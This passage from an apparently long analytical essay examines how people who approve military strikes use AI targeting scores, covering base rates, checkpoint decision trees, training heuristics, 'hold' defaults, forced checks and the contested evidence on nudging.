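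Newer work on military displays goes beyond a single reliability figure. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, deals with targets beyond the horizon, where evidence is often sparse. It lists four difficulties in combining sources:

- The evidence may be imprecise, such as a blurred outline that could be a launcher or a crane.
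- It may belong to another object, for instance when two vehicles pass close together and the software mixes up their tracks.
- Two sources may contradict each other.
- The object may be something that nobody put on the list of possibilities.

The Bayes' rule calculation above leaves out most of this. It assumes that every vehicle is either a launcher or an "other", and that the radar and camera detected the same vehicle. A transferable belief model lets software assign some belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. The software might assign 50% to "launcher" and 20% to "launcher or crane", and leave 30% uncommitted. An ordinary probability distribution would have to divide that 30% among the possibilities, so the approver wouldn't know that it represented ignorance.

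*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that aids must convey such ignorance to their users. This seems right, but it makes the approver's task harder. If three-quarters of people fail with two plain counts, many will struggle with belief that isn't assigned to any single answer. They may learn more from a short label such as "no second source" than from a third percentage.

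*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback meant to bring people's trust into line with an automated adviser's real accuracy. The feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but making the adviser more transparent did. The study did not test targeting, but it suggests that telling approvers they trust a system too much or too little may not improve their decisions.

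### Where the numbers come from

A score is well calibrated if it matches the real frequency, so that 94 out of every 100 vehicles scoring 94 are launchers. Many scores are poorly calibrated, and even a test done in good faith can give misleading results. Suppose the developer tries the aid on 1,000 launchers and 1,000 lorries. With the same error rates as before, it flags 900 launchers and 50 lorries, so nearly 95% of its flags are right. In farm country, the figure falls to 15% because only 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, compared with half of those in the test.

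The best remedy is to count how many flagged vehicles are launchers in the place where the force is using the aid, with separate counts for high and low scores. Suppose 60 of the 585 flagged vehicles scored 90 or more, and 36 of those were launchers, compared with only 54 of the other 525. A vehicle with a high score would then have a 60% chance of being a launcher, and one with a low score about 10%. The boosted screen would hide this difference because it removes the scores and prints one count for all flagged vehicles. Keeping the scores and printing the matching count beside each would be better.

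Such a tally has to be large to give a precise estimate. If 2 of 13 flagged vehicles are launchers, the observed share is about 15%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 45%. With 90 of 585, the observed share is the same, but the range is roughly 13% to 18%. An approver who sees only "15%" can't tell these cases apart, so the score should include the counts.

Someone also has to find out what each flagged vehicle was, including those the force did not strike. That takes sensors and analysts that commanders may want elsewhere. If the unit records only the vehicles it struck and assumes that every wreck was a launcher, the aid will look perfect.

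Outsiders have trouble getting figures on how reliable targeting aids are. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot?*, Jamieson said that the people behind such technology don't want to disclose its reliability because the information is sensitive. His group therefore studied how reliable an aid would need to be to help a soldier. An army may have good reasons to keep the figure from the enemy, but they don't justify withholding it from the people who approve its targets.

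Even a good tally goes out of date. If the force destroys 90 of the 100 launchers, the aid will still flag about 500 ordinary vehicles, and the share of flags that are right will drop from 15% to 2%, just when officers have got used to finding launchers. The enemy can also change the numbers by hiding launchers under farm tarpaulins or building decoys.

When nobody knows the base rate, people assume one. In a Canadian experiment that Bryant describes, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they reported more enemies and mistook friends or neutral people for enemies slightly more often. The instructions had served as a base rate that nobody had checked for accuracy.

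The public also tends to assume the worst about strangers in a war zone. According to Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024), about 1 in 4 Americans in a study supported a strike that would kill a civilian, but 53% supported it if the bystander was "unidentified". The researchers think people assumed that an unidentified person was an enemy. Trained officers may do better than the public, but an approver who silently assumes that half the vehicles are launchers will get a very wrong answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

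When the base rate is uncertain, she can try several. If the area could contain anywhere from 10 to 500 launchers, the chance after both checks ranges from 15% to 90% in the table, which is wide enough to be a reason to look again before striking.

### What a probability leaves open

The law of war sets no percentage at which a vehicle becomes a lawful target. It requires feasible steps to verify the target, so it matters both what the approver knows and what she could still find out. If a drone could take a closer look within a minute, striking at 65% would be hard to defend.

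Even if the approver were certain that a vehicle was a launcher, the rule against excessive harm to civilians would still apply. A vehicle that is 98% likely to be a launcher may be parked beside a full school. The approver still has to decide whether the expected harm to the children would be excessive, which the 98% does not measure.

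## Simple decision rules for the use of force

An approver with thirty seconds for each vehicle may not have time for even a short calculation. A fast-and-frugal tree, like the checking rule in the twelve-vehicle example, needs no arithmetic. Researchers have built such trees for two military tasks that resemble targeting: deciding whether a car approaching a checkpoint is hostile, and deciding how a platoon should secure a road junction.

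### How the trees work

Each question in a fast-and-frugal tree has at least one answer that ends the process with a decision. Both answers to the last question end it, so a tree with three questions has four exits. The New York City Fire Department used such a tree to sort the injured on 11 September 2001, according to Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*. The first question was whether the person could walk. If so, they did not need urgent help, and the crew moved on.

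*FFTrees* (Phillips, Neth and colleagues, 2017) contrasts fast-and-frugal trees with regression, which multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results, so strong evidence on one point can outweigh weak evidence on another. In a tree, nothing that comes after an exit can change the decision. If an approver's first question is whether a second source shows a launcher, and none does, she holds off on approving the vehicle as a target, however high its score.

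*Tying up loose ends* (Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel, 2014) explains that where a rule's exits are placed determines which error is more common. Suppose a rule has three independent checks, each of which recognises 90% of real launchers. If a vehicle must pass all three, the approver can authorise strikes on only about 73 of every 100 launchers, but on few lorries. If passing any one check is enough, the approver can authorise strikes on almost every launcher, but also on many more lorries. The checks are the same in both rules, so choosing between them requires somebody to decide which error is worse.

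### Why ignoring information can help

More information helps only if people know how much weight to give it, and they have to learn the weights from past cases. Suppose a unit has records of ten launchers, eight of which happened to stand beside a barn. A method that uses every detail may treat barns as a sign of launchers. It will then fit the old cases very well but do badly on new ones, a problem called overfitting. A rule with only three questions is less likely to include such coincidences.

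In civilian data, this protection mostly narrows the gap between simple and complex methods. *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research* (Keller and Katsikopoulos, 2016) describes a test on 30 datasets, 11 of them medical. When the methods learned from 85% of the cases, the best complex method classified 82% of new cases correctly and the best tree 78%. When they learned from only 15%, the figures were 76% and 75%. In a test by Phillips and colleagues on ten datasets, the trees ignored 87% of the available information and scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the best rival scored 0.86 on the eight datasets it could handle.

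Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that ignoring information is never the best policy. They built a series of models ranging from ordinary regression to a rule that counts the signs for and against. In all 20 of their datasets, a model in between, which gave uncertain information less weight without discarding it, did better than the counting rule. They also found that a simple rule for predicting house prices beat regression when both had 20 cases to learn from, but lost when both had 100.

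This objection is right about computers, but a soldier can't adjust the weights of a dozen signs in her head while a car drives towards her. The better argument for trees is that people can use them under pressure, often with little loss of accuracy. Phillips and colleagues add that trees do poorly when many weak signs are informative only in combination. A well-hidden launcher may be such a case, if the only clues are faint tracks, a little heat and an odd parking place.

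### Vehicles approaching NATO forces

In the NATO-led force's own data, incidents in which soldiers escalated force were the "single greatest cause of civilian casualties" in Afghanistan, according to *Dangerous feelings* (Gregory, 2019). Soldiers facing an oncoming vehicle had a sequence of five steps: shout, show a weapon, fire a warning shot, fire into the grille or tyres, and destroy the vehicle. The official guidance was to follow these steps "if time and circumstances permit", but it did not include instructions for recognising an attacker.

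Keller and Katsikopoulos studied 1,060 reports, published by WikiLeaks, of such encounters between January 2004 and December 2009. Seven described suicide attacks. In the other 1,053, nobody in the vehicle was hostile, yet soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians. The soldiers relied almost entirely on whether the driver obeyed them. They nearly always escalated when the driver did not, and they stopped escalating as soon as the driver did.

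The researchers proposed this rule instead:

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as civilian.
2. Does it slow down, stop or move aside when soldiers signal? If not, treat it as hostile.
3. Are there other signs of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat it as hostile. If not, treat it as civilian.

Keller and Katsikopoulos drew the rule from military literature and interviews with eight German military personnel who had served at checkpoints in Kosovo or fought in Afghanistan, according to Science News' *Decision tree for soldiers could reduce civilian deaths*. The first question is based on the idea that insurgents would not waste two bombers on one car. They wrote the rule before they obtained the reports, so they could not have fitted the rule to the reports.

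One report describes an incident in which the rule could have helped. Intelligence had warned of a Toyota Corolla carrying a bomb, and soldiers fired on a white Corolla that kept coming after they told the driver to stop. They wounded two local people, one of them a child. The rule would have classed the car as civilian because there was a second person in it.

| Type of vehicle | Civilian vehicles in the reports | Classed as hostile under the rule | Civilians soldiers injured or killed |
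|---|---|---|---|
| More than one occupant | 890 | 0 | 183 |
| One occupant, did not comply | 74 | 74 | 10 |
| One occupant, complied, no other signs | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| One occupant, complied, other signs | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 1,053 | 78 | 204 |

The rule is also quick. It asks one question for the 890 vehicles with several occupants, two for the 74 with a lone driver who did not comply, and three for the other 89, an average of 1.2 questions per vehicle.

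### From 204 casualties to 78

Keller and Katsikopoulos compare 204 people whom soldiers injured or killed with 78 lone drivers whom the rule would have classed as hostile. They present the difference as a cut in civilian casualties of more than 60%, although the two figures measure different things. Soldiers met those same 78 drivers and harmed 13 of them.

The figure of zero casualties for full cars is just as artificial. Keller and Katsikopoulos would still let soldiers fire warning shots at a vehicle classed as civilian. In the 733 incidents where a warning shot was the highest step, 33 civilians were harmed. At that rate, the 890 full cars would have produced about 40 casualties. Even if soldiers had also shot all 78 drivers classed as hostile, the total would have been about 120. The true figure could therefore be above or below 78, but it would probably have been well below 204, because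 most of the casualties came from full cars that the rule would have spared.

Among lone drivers who did not comply, there were 10 actual casualties, and the rule would class 74 drivers as hostile. Soldiers would not necessarily shoot all 74, but Keller and Katsikopoulos suggest that it might make sense to begin with a warning shot or even a disabling shot against a hostile vehicle, to save time. That would probably harm more than ten of these drivers. The rule shifts danger from families to people who drive alone, including those who cannot stop because their brakes have failed.

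A fall in civilian casualties doesn't by itself show that a rule is good. A rule that no vehicle is ever hostile would have brought the count in these 1,053 incidents to zero, but it would have let all seven bombers through. A proper comparison of the rules would also require knowing how many attackers each would stop, which the reports don't show. For each of the seven attacks, they describe the damage and mention one attacker, but they don't record whether he obeyed signals or showed other signs of a threat. Keller and Katsikopoulos think their rule would probably have made soldiers safer, but it would still have cleared a lone bomber who slowed down and matched no intelligence report.

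Seven attacks are also too few to establish that bombers come alone. Even if a third of all bombers brought someone with them, there would be about a 6% chance that all seven came alone.

Other errors don't appear in the reports. Soldiers wrote a report only if they went beyond shouting, so a lone driver who stopped at the first signal isn't in the data. The rule would class him as hostile if his car matched an intelligence report, and nobody knows how many such drivers there were. Occupants may also be harder to count through a dusty windscreen at a distance than afterwards. Keller and Katsikopoulos suggest that telescopic sights or infrared equipment could help.

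Attackers can exploit the first question once they guess it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Bombers are said to use young decoys*, a US general described how soldiers in Baghdad in 2007 let a car through a checkpoint because there were two children in the back seat. The adults parked it, ran and set off the bomb, killing both children and three bystanders. An Iraqi police account reported by CBS News appeared to confirm this. Keller and Katsikopoulos say that a force could adapt the tree if attackers began to exploit it. But dropping the first question would remove the protection for full cars, which accounts for nearly all the benefit.

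All of this comes from a reanalysis of old reports, and Keller himself told Science News that a drug at the same stage would be ready for a clinical trial.

### Simulated checkpoints

Keller's 2014 study with Czienskowski and Feufel tested a related rule, which used speed instead of compliance, in some 200,000 simulated encounters. The best versions, which also specified which steps of force to use, stopped about 80% of attackers and harmed people in about 2% of civilian vehicles. The researchers had to take the frequency of each sign from German instructors who had served in Kosovo but not in Afghanistan.

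The instructors' estimates imply that about 2 in every 100 vehicles carried an attacker. At that base rate, for every 10,000 vehicles that approached, soldiers would stop about 168 attackers and harm people in 196 civilian vehicles. If only 1 vehicle in 10,000 carried an attacker and the error rates stayed the same, they would stop less than one attacker on average and harm people in about 200 civilian vehicles. The results of a checkpoint rule therefore depend on the base rate, as those of a target score do.

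The 2026 experiment tested whether people can use the checkpoint tree. Its 186 participants, only two of whom had been professional soldiers, watched simulated vehicles approach and had roughly 17 to 28 seconds to classify each one. A third learned the fast-and-frugal tree, and the others learned either a longer tree that always used all three questions or a table of risks. All three aids gave the same answer for every vehicle, so the experiment could show which was easiest to use but not whether the answers were right.

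| | Fast-and-frugal tree | Longer tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Participants who later recalled the aid perfectly | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The differences in error rate were small to moderate by Keller and colleagues' own measures, although they call all the effects large in their summary. The advantage in memory was clearer, but the recall test came only about 15 minutes after the learning phase. Participants still misapplied the simplest aid one time in ten, even in a quiet laboratory with feedback after every vehicle.

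Keller and colleagues say that armed forces have used the tree in training before deployment, but they give no figures on whether soldiers trained with it harmed fewer civilians. Keller and Katsikopoulos also wrote a best-practice report for the German armed forces.

### A rule for British platoon commanders

A trial with the British Army, funded by the UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, comes closer to testing a boost. In *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics in Military Decision Making*, Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020) examined whether junior officers could learn a short rule taken from experts. The task was to secure a road junction so that a convoy could pass.

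The researchers wrote 32 versions of the task, varying 14 factors such as visibility and enemy strength. For each version, six instructors from the Infantry Battle School rated how correct it would be to attack, defend, withdraw or call for outside firepower. The researchers then worked out which factors most influenced the ratings. Three were enough to predict about 80% of the instructors' decisions: how good the platoon's own approach was, how strong the enemy was, and the situation of civilians. Although these factors predict most of the decisions, the instructors may have reasoned quite differently.

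The researchers randomly assigned 58 officer cadets and junior officers, none with operational experience, to two groups. Both groups first rated the four options in three scenarios. One group then trained for about two hours before rating three more scenarios, while the other rated three more without training. The trained group had to use the rule from memory, and the untrained group used the Army's standard method, which they already knew.

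The study measured accuracy by how close participants' ratings were to the instructors' average rating on a six-point scale. Trained participants were off by an average of 0.98 points, compared with 1.06 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .30). The trained group reported lower mental demand (p = .049), but the groups did not detectably differ in time pressure, effort or overall workload.

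Banks and colleagues conclude that the trained officers decided as accurately as the others, but their result does not quite prove this, because a test with too few participants can miss a real difference. To show that two methods are equally accurate, researchers have to state beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the plausible range of differences lies within that limit. Banks and colleagues set no such limit. A rough calculation from their averages, assuming two groups of equal size, gives a range from 0.22 points better with the rule to 0.06 points worse. A large loss of accuracy on this task therefore looks unlikely, and a modest gain is possible.

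The test also favoured the trained group. The researchers drew its six scenarios from the 32 they had used to build the rule, and marked the answers against those of the same six instructors. Trained participants had in effect learned a summary of the marking scheme, yet they still did not score detectably better, which is a little disappointing. No one established whether the instructors' answers would have worked in battle.

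The result for mental demand is fragile too. If training had no real effect on any of five independent workload measures, there would still be about a 23% chance of at least one p-value below .05. The researchers had predicted this effect, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But fatigue could account for some of the gap, because the control group went straight from the first set of scenarios to the second, while the trained group had a break and a training session in between.

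The rule did not seem faster to its users, perhaps because the control group had practised the standard method for so long. The trial had no follow-up weeks later, so it is unclear whether the officers kept the skill.

Banks and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to train people to ignore most of the information they have. In targeting, the answer depends on which decision the rule lets an approver make early. An approver who withholds approval after the first question harms nobody by ignoring the rest, unless the vehicle is a launcher that then fires. One who approves early may have skipped a check she had time to make, and so failed in her duty to verify the target. The checkpoint rule allows a driver to be classed as hostile after two questions because a bomber may be seconds away. An approver looking at a parked lorry is rarely so short of time, so her rule should permit approval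 only at the last question.

### If a machine answers the questions

The soldiers in Afghanistan had to count the people in a car themselves. Software could count them in an infrared image, detect whether the vehicle was braking and check it against intelligence files. Gregory studied 154 declassified reports from Iraq and found that soldiers took ordinary driving, such as swaying into the wrong lane, as a sign of hostile intent (summarised in Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq*). Software might make the second question fairer by measuring every driver's braking in the same way, though someone would still have to decide how much braking counts as compliance.

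But a misreading early in a tree can decide the case before any other evidence is considered. If the software mistook 5% of the 890 full cars for cars with one occupant, about 45 would go on to the second question, where the rule would classify them as hostile if they failed to stop. The software might also count a bomber and a large bag on the passenger seat as two people. The rule would then clear him at once, even if his number plate was in the intelligence file. The 2014 simulation assumed that soldiers read every sign correctly, so its 80% and 2% figures don't account for such errors.

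The third question, about "other signs of a threat", is a catch-all, and the 2014 study acknowledges that it brings in subjective judgement. If the software answers it with a threat score, the soldier again relies on a number she can't check. The same could happen with the twelve vehicles, where the approver's last question is whether she can name the feature that makes this vehicle a launcher. If the aid prints "launch rail" beside the picture, she can name a feature without having looked for it. Three answers from one image model may also share the same mistake, just as the lorries carrying pipes could fool both camera and radar.

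Automation also weakens the reason for so short a rule. Software can weigh fifty signs at once, so by Parpart and colleagues' argument it should not discard any. A short rule is still easier for people to inspect. Phillips and colleagues imagine a doctor whose decision tree for diagnosing heart disease drops from 90% accuracy to 50% within a year. She can compare the results at each exit with last year's and find the question that has stopped working.

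A targeting unit could do the same if it recorded which answer settled each nomination and later found out what the vehicle was. But a bad result at one exit could mean either that the question was poor or that the software had misread the picture. To find out which, people would have to answer the same questions for a sample of vehicles without seeing the software's answers.

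## The case for steering the approver by design

A short rule or a lesson in base rates helps only if the approver uses it, and she is most likely to forget it at the end of a night shift. A redesigned screen can still influence her then, and it requires little training. Every screen has some order and default, and if a force doesn't choose the default, it will probably be whatever the programmer found convenient. Advocates of nudging therefore want designers to choose a cautious order and default.

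The machine's advice already steers people. Li, Lu and Yin (2024) treated such advice as a nudge in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, a study of people predicting diabetes with the help of software. In their model, each person weights each fact about a case, and the software's recommendation shifts those weights. The model predicted people's decisions better than rival models did. If a score of 94 already pushes an approver towards "launcher", a cautious default counteracts that push.

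Research on medical diagnosis comes close to comparing steering with teaching. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites findings that checklists, time-outs and other devices used at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than educational strategies did. But the educational strategies mainly made clinicians aware of common pitfalls. An advocate of boosting could fairly reply that teaching a specific skill, such as turning probabilities into counts, might have worked better.

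### Whom the nudge protects

The usual complaint against nudges is that they treat adults as unable to run their own lives. It is weaker in targeting, because a "hold" default limits what the approver does to the person targeted rather than how she runs her own life. People who resent being steered towards a healthy lunch generally accept speed limits outside schools, which protect children.

In *The ethics of boost* (2025), the philosopher Luc Bovens discusses a civilian example, breast screening. Out of 200 women, four die of breast cancer without screening and three with it, and for each woman saved, three are treated needlessly. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish a graphic that made these numbers especially clear, and Bovens wonders whether it feared the graphic would discourage women from being screened. He suggests that where understanding and survival conflict, "we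 may just want to boost a bit less".

The case for steering is stronger for people who approve targets than for patients in a clinic. A supporter of boosting can argue that a woman who declines medical screening has the right to risk her own life. That argument doesn't cover an approver who understands the odds perfectly and still approves carelessly, because she is risking someone else's life.

However, a launcher left on hold may fire on a town, and the people there have no say in the screen's design either. The argument supports whichever default leads to less wrongful harm, which depends partly on the base rate. When 90 of 585 flagged vehicles are launchers, "hold" is a sensible default for the 85% that are not. Once the rocket brigade has moved in and 82% of flagged vehicles are launchers, "hold" delays the correct decision for most of them. Even then, "hold" has some merit, because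 the approver can often strike a vehicle a few minutes later but can never undo a strike.

Concern for third parties may also justify more than a nudge, because a nudge leaves the approver free to ignore the default even when other people's lives are at stake. Where the force can state a requirement in advance, such as a second source for every strike, it should disable the "approve" button until the approver has met it. Nudges suit the remaining cases, in which a designer knows which mistake is likely but not which vehicles it will affect.

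### Three devices for the twelve vehicles

With a "hold" default, every row starts on "hold" until the approver changes it. Defaults influence people partly because changing them takes effort and partly because they seem to carry a recommendation. *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* (Van Gestel, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2020) adds that people feel they would lose something they already had. In an analysis the paper cites, the size of default effects varied with recommendation and the sense of loss but not with effort, although the analysts classified the studies only afterwards. If recommendation matters most, a "hold" default will lose much of its influence in a unit whose commander complains every morning about vehicles left on hold.

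In one design, an approver who opens a row reads the evidence against nominating the vehicle before she sees its picture or score. She might read that the radar found nothing and that the vehicle spent the morning at a grain store. She then looks at the picture with a rival explanation in mind. This order is meant to counter anchoring, the pull of whatever people see first. Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023), in *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, expect people to adopt a machine's recommendation more readily if they see it before they have formed a view.

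A forced check hides the aid's score until the approver has clicked "launcher", "other" or "can't tell". If the aid's answer differs from hers, she has to compare the two. She also has a record of what she thought before the aid could influence her.

### Defaults under mental load

The best evidence that defaults influence people whose minds are occupied comes from a civilian experiment by Van Gestel and colleagues. They asked 840 British adults to imagine renting a new flat and to choose from 14 green amenities, each adding £2 to £8 to the monthly rent. Half saw a list with every amenity preselected, and the rest saw one with none preselected. While choosing, they had to remember a pattern of dots, either four in a straight line or five scattered across a grid.

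People kept an average of 11.75 amenities when the list started full and chose 5.60 when it started empty. Increasing mental load with a harder dot pattern made no detectable difference. Among people with the full list, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly one amenity.

In a second experiment with 372 people, the researchers told half of them to think carefully and prepare at least three reasons for their choice. They expected this to weaken the default's effect, but they detected no weakening. People chose an average of 11.06 amenities with the full list and 5.45 with the empty one. Those told to think carefully chose about one fewer, whichever list they had.

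A "hold" default should therefore work on both tired and careful approvers, but unfortunately an "approve" default probably would too. The choices in the experiment were hypothetical, though, and remembering dots is a mild burden compared with making a decision while an aircraft runs out of fuel.

Van Gestel and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who put their preferences into words before choosing were less affected by a default, while making people take extra time did not reduce its effect. If approvers are similar, a ten-second pause would do little to counter an "approve" default, and having them record a judgement first might do more.

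### The dispute over average effects

It is much less clear how well nudges work in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. But journals publish successes more readily than failures, which can inflate such an average.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for that bias and estimated an average effect of 0.04. Their main analysis favoured neither an effect nor its absence, though the title is easy to misread as a finding that nudging doesn't work. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11, and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

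Their results also differ by type of nudge. The corrected average effect was 0.12 for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, and the evidence was inconclusive. It was 0.00 for nudges that supply information, with odds of about 34 to 1 against an average effect. This gives some reason to doubt that showing contrary evidence first on the screen would work, since that design relies on information as well as order.

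Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between –0.01 and 0.08. They were pessimistic about nudges in general but made an exception for defaults. The analysis of defaults they cite found an average effect of 0.68, though with wide variation.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the near-zero averages. About 91% of the published effects are positive, but the corrections for publication bias assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A bell curve centred near zero has about as many harmful effects as helpful ones, so under that assumption researchers must have left many harmful results unpublished. The true effects might instead be lopsided, with many small benefits and a few large ones, and the published results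 can't show which account is right.

This is a good objection to the claim that nudges don't work. Replication Index then averages the positive effects alone and gets 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These averages are less reassuring than they sound, because a designer doesn't know beforehand whether her own nudge will have a positive effect. If effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, half of all nudges would backfire, yet the positive effects would still average about 0.24.

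Larger syntheses have not ended the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covers 1,638 studies and finds an average effect of 0.27. This becomes 0.29 after one correction for bias and 0.004 after another, which may overcorrect. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts, and its average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. Hertwig co-wrote that paper, and it includes boosts, so advocates of boosting can't treat publication bias as a problem for nudging alone.

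Government trials avoid most of this bias because researchers can obtain the full record. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison of 126 such trials, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. Nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points in the government trials and 8.7 points in the journal trials. The comparison excluded changes to defaults, so it is a poor guide to what a "hold" default would do.

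All these figures come from civilian behaviour such as eating, saving and using energy. They are good reason for a military force to expect a default to have more effect than a warning label, but they do not justify installing either without testing it on the force's own approvers.

### What forced checks achieve

Buçinca and colleagues tested forced checks with 199 people recruited online in the United States. For each pictured meal, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI helped them and was right 75% of the time. Its errors came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, much as a targeting aid might misidentify a vehicle.

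Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, in some cases with a note of its confidence. The rest faced one of three forced checks: they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Each person tried two of the designs, answering 12 scored questions with each.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced check |
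|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the wrong ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forced checks more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice from the AI, but people with no AI did far better on the same questions. The three checks did not differ significantly, so the 30-second wait had no clear advantage over a click, and it would use up all the time the approver has for one vehicle.

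Forced checks also did not improve accuracy overall, so if they helped when the AI was wrong, they must have done some harm when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, the share of correct ingredient choices fell from about 72% to 67%, though the researchers did not test this difference. Li and colleagues likewise warn that people who decide first may make too little use of good advice. If the same happened in targeting, approvers would strike fewer lorries but leave more launchers on hold.

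Participants rated the forced checks as more complex. They also tended to handle wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The dislike came mainly from people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Their average rating for wanting to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44 out of 5, while people who scored low on the trait showed no significant change. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such checks more willingly.

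The people who disliked the checks most also seemed to gain the most from them. When the AI was wrong, completely correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among those high in need for cognition, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, an increase that may be due to chance. On the easier step of finding the ingredient, the two groups gained almost equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The gap may therefore arise mainly on hard tasks. A force can't assume that a check will help the approvers least inclined to question the machine.

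A 2025 follow-up, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested a subtler check, an incomplete explanation that people had to finish themselves. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. People high in need for cognition again benefited more. Both tasks let people verify an explanation directly, which an approver often can't do with a blurred image.

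### Steering towards approval

A headquarters that wants more strikes can use the same devices. It could start every row on "approve", show the most incriminating evidence first and demand a written reason for each rejection but none for an approval. Defaults can serve bad ends as well as good ones. In two field experiments reported in *Default nudges in snacking*, Franken, Briers and colleagues found that unhealthy defaults could significantly influence what people chose.

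Giving up nudges would not remove this danger, because the screen would still have an order and a default. Training would help an approver notice a bad default, but the experiments with green amenities suggest that careful thought may not cancel its effect. The force therefore needs rules for the screen, such as a rule that approving must never take less effort than holding.

Whoever sets the default also influences many lethal decisions without being seen. Suppose a force handles 1,000 nominations a day and a new default changes the outcome of one in a hundred. The default would change ten decisions a day, and no approver could say which ten. An investigator looking into a single strike would find an officer who approved it for reasons that seemed to be her own.

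The best reply is that the force should handle a default as it would an order, by publishing it to approvers and legal advisers with the reason for it and the name of the officer who authorised it. The force would also store the version of the screen with the record of each strike. Disclosing a default need not destroy its effect. The people choosing amenities could see that the list was preselected, and the instructions told them so, yet they kept most of the items.

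Auditors could test what a default does, which publication alone won't reveal, by giving approvers recorded cases in which the auditors already know what each vehicle was. They could assign the old and new defaults at random and count both wrong approvals and missed launchers. This would expose a default that speeds up approval but endangers drivers of misidentified vehicles, or a cautious one that lets too many launchers escape.

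Bovens argues that people can license nudges, as when someone asks a spouse to plan healthier meals or voters elect a government that nudges them. He adds that nudges should be transparent and easy to resist. Approvers could license the nudges on their own screen, but the driver, who may be a citizen of another country, can't. An inspector from outside the chain of command could at least examine the screen's defaults with the driver's interests in mind.

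### Learning to click through

Approvers may also stop taking a forced check seriously. After a few hundred vehicles, they can start clicking "launcher" just to make the score appear. *Pattern Playground's cognitive forcing functions*, an unsigned guide for interface designers, warns that users learn the quickest way through a check that the stakes don't seem to justify, but it gives no data. The meal experiment lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show whether this happens. The phone app's delay still worked after six weeks, but its users had chosen to use it.

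A force can detect the problem by mixing in recordings of vehicles it has already identified. If an approver marks obvious lorries as launchers, or answers faster than anyone could study a picture, the check has stopped working. The test must stay separate from live strikes so no one mistakes a recording for a real target.

Using checks less often might also keep them from becoming routine. Buçinca and colleagues propose reserving them for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, taking account of the AI's uncertainty. But lorries carrying steel pipes may fool both the camera and the radar, and the AI would then assign high confidence to a wrong nomination. A random sample of high-confidence nominations should therefore get a check too.

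### Between a nudge and a boost

Like the ten-second pause, a forced check is hard to call a nudge because the approver can't skip it. It also favours neither "approve" nor "hold". It relies on her judgement, as a boost does, but it is built into the screen and doesn't directly teach her anything.

Ganapini and colleagues count having people decide before they see the machine's recommendation as a nudge towards slow thinking. They also suggest letting people choose, after deciding, whether to see it. They prefer both designs where human agency and learning matter, but would show the recommendation first when the machine's confidence is high and it has a better record than people. In targeting, that rule would mean approvers no longer decide first after a long run of good advice, when they have the least reason to keep scrutinising recommendations.

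Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish a boost from a nudge by whether the effect lasts after the intervention is removed. If the approver moves to a unit with the old screen and still forms her own view before looking at the score, the check has become a boost. Buçinca and colleagues did not report whether people kept any such habit when they went from a forced check to a plain screen. Bovens doubts that these labels settle moral questions and would look at the details of the design instead.

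The approver's existing skill and the feedback she gets seem to matter most. Without AI, the people judging meals found the right ingredient about half the time, but an approver who can't tell a launcher from a crane would only be recording a guess. If analysts later establish what each vehicle was and show her the result beside her first answer, she can learn which lorries she misidentifies. Without that feedback, she could record a thousand judgements without improving.

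## The view that boosts and nudges do not differ morally

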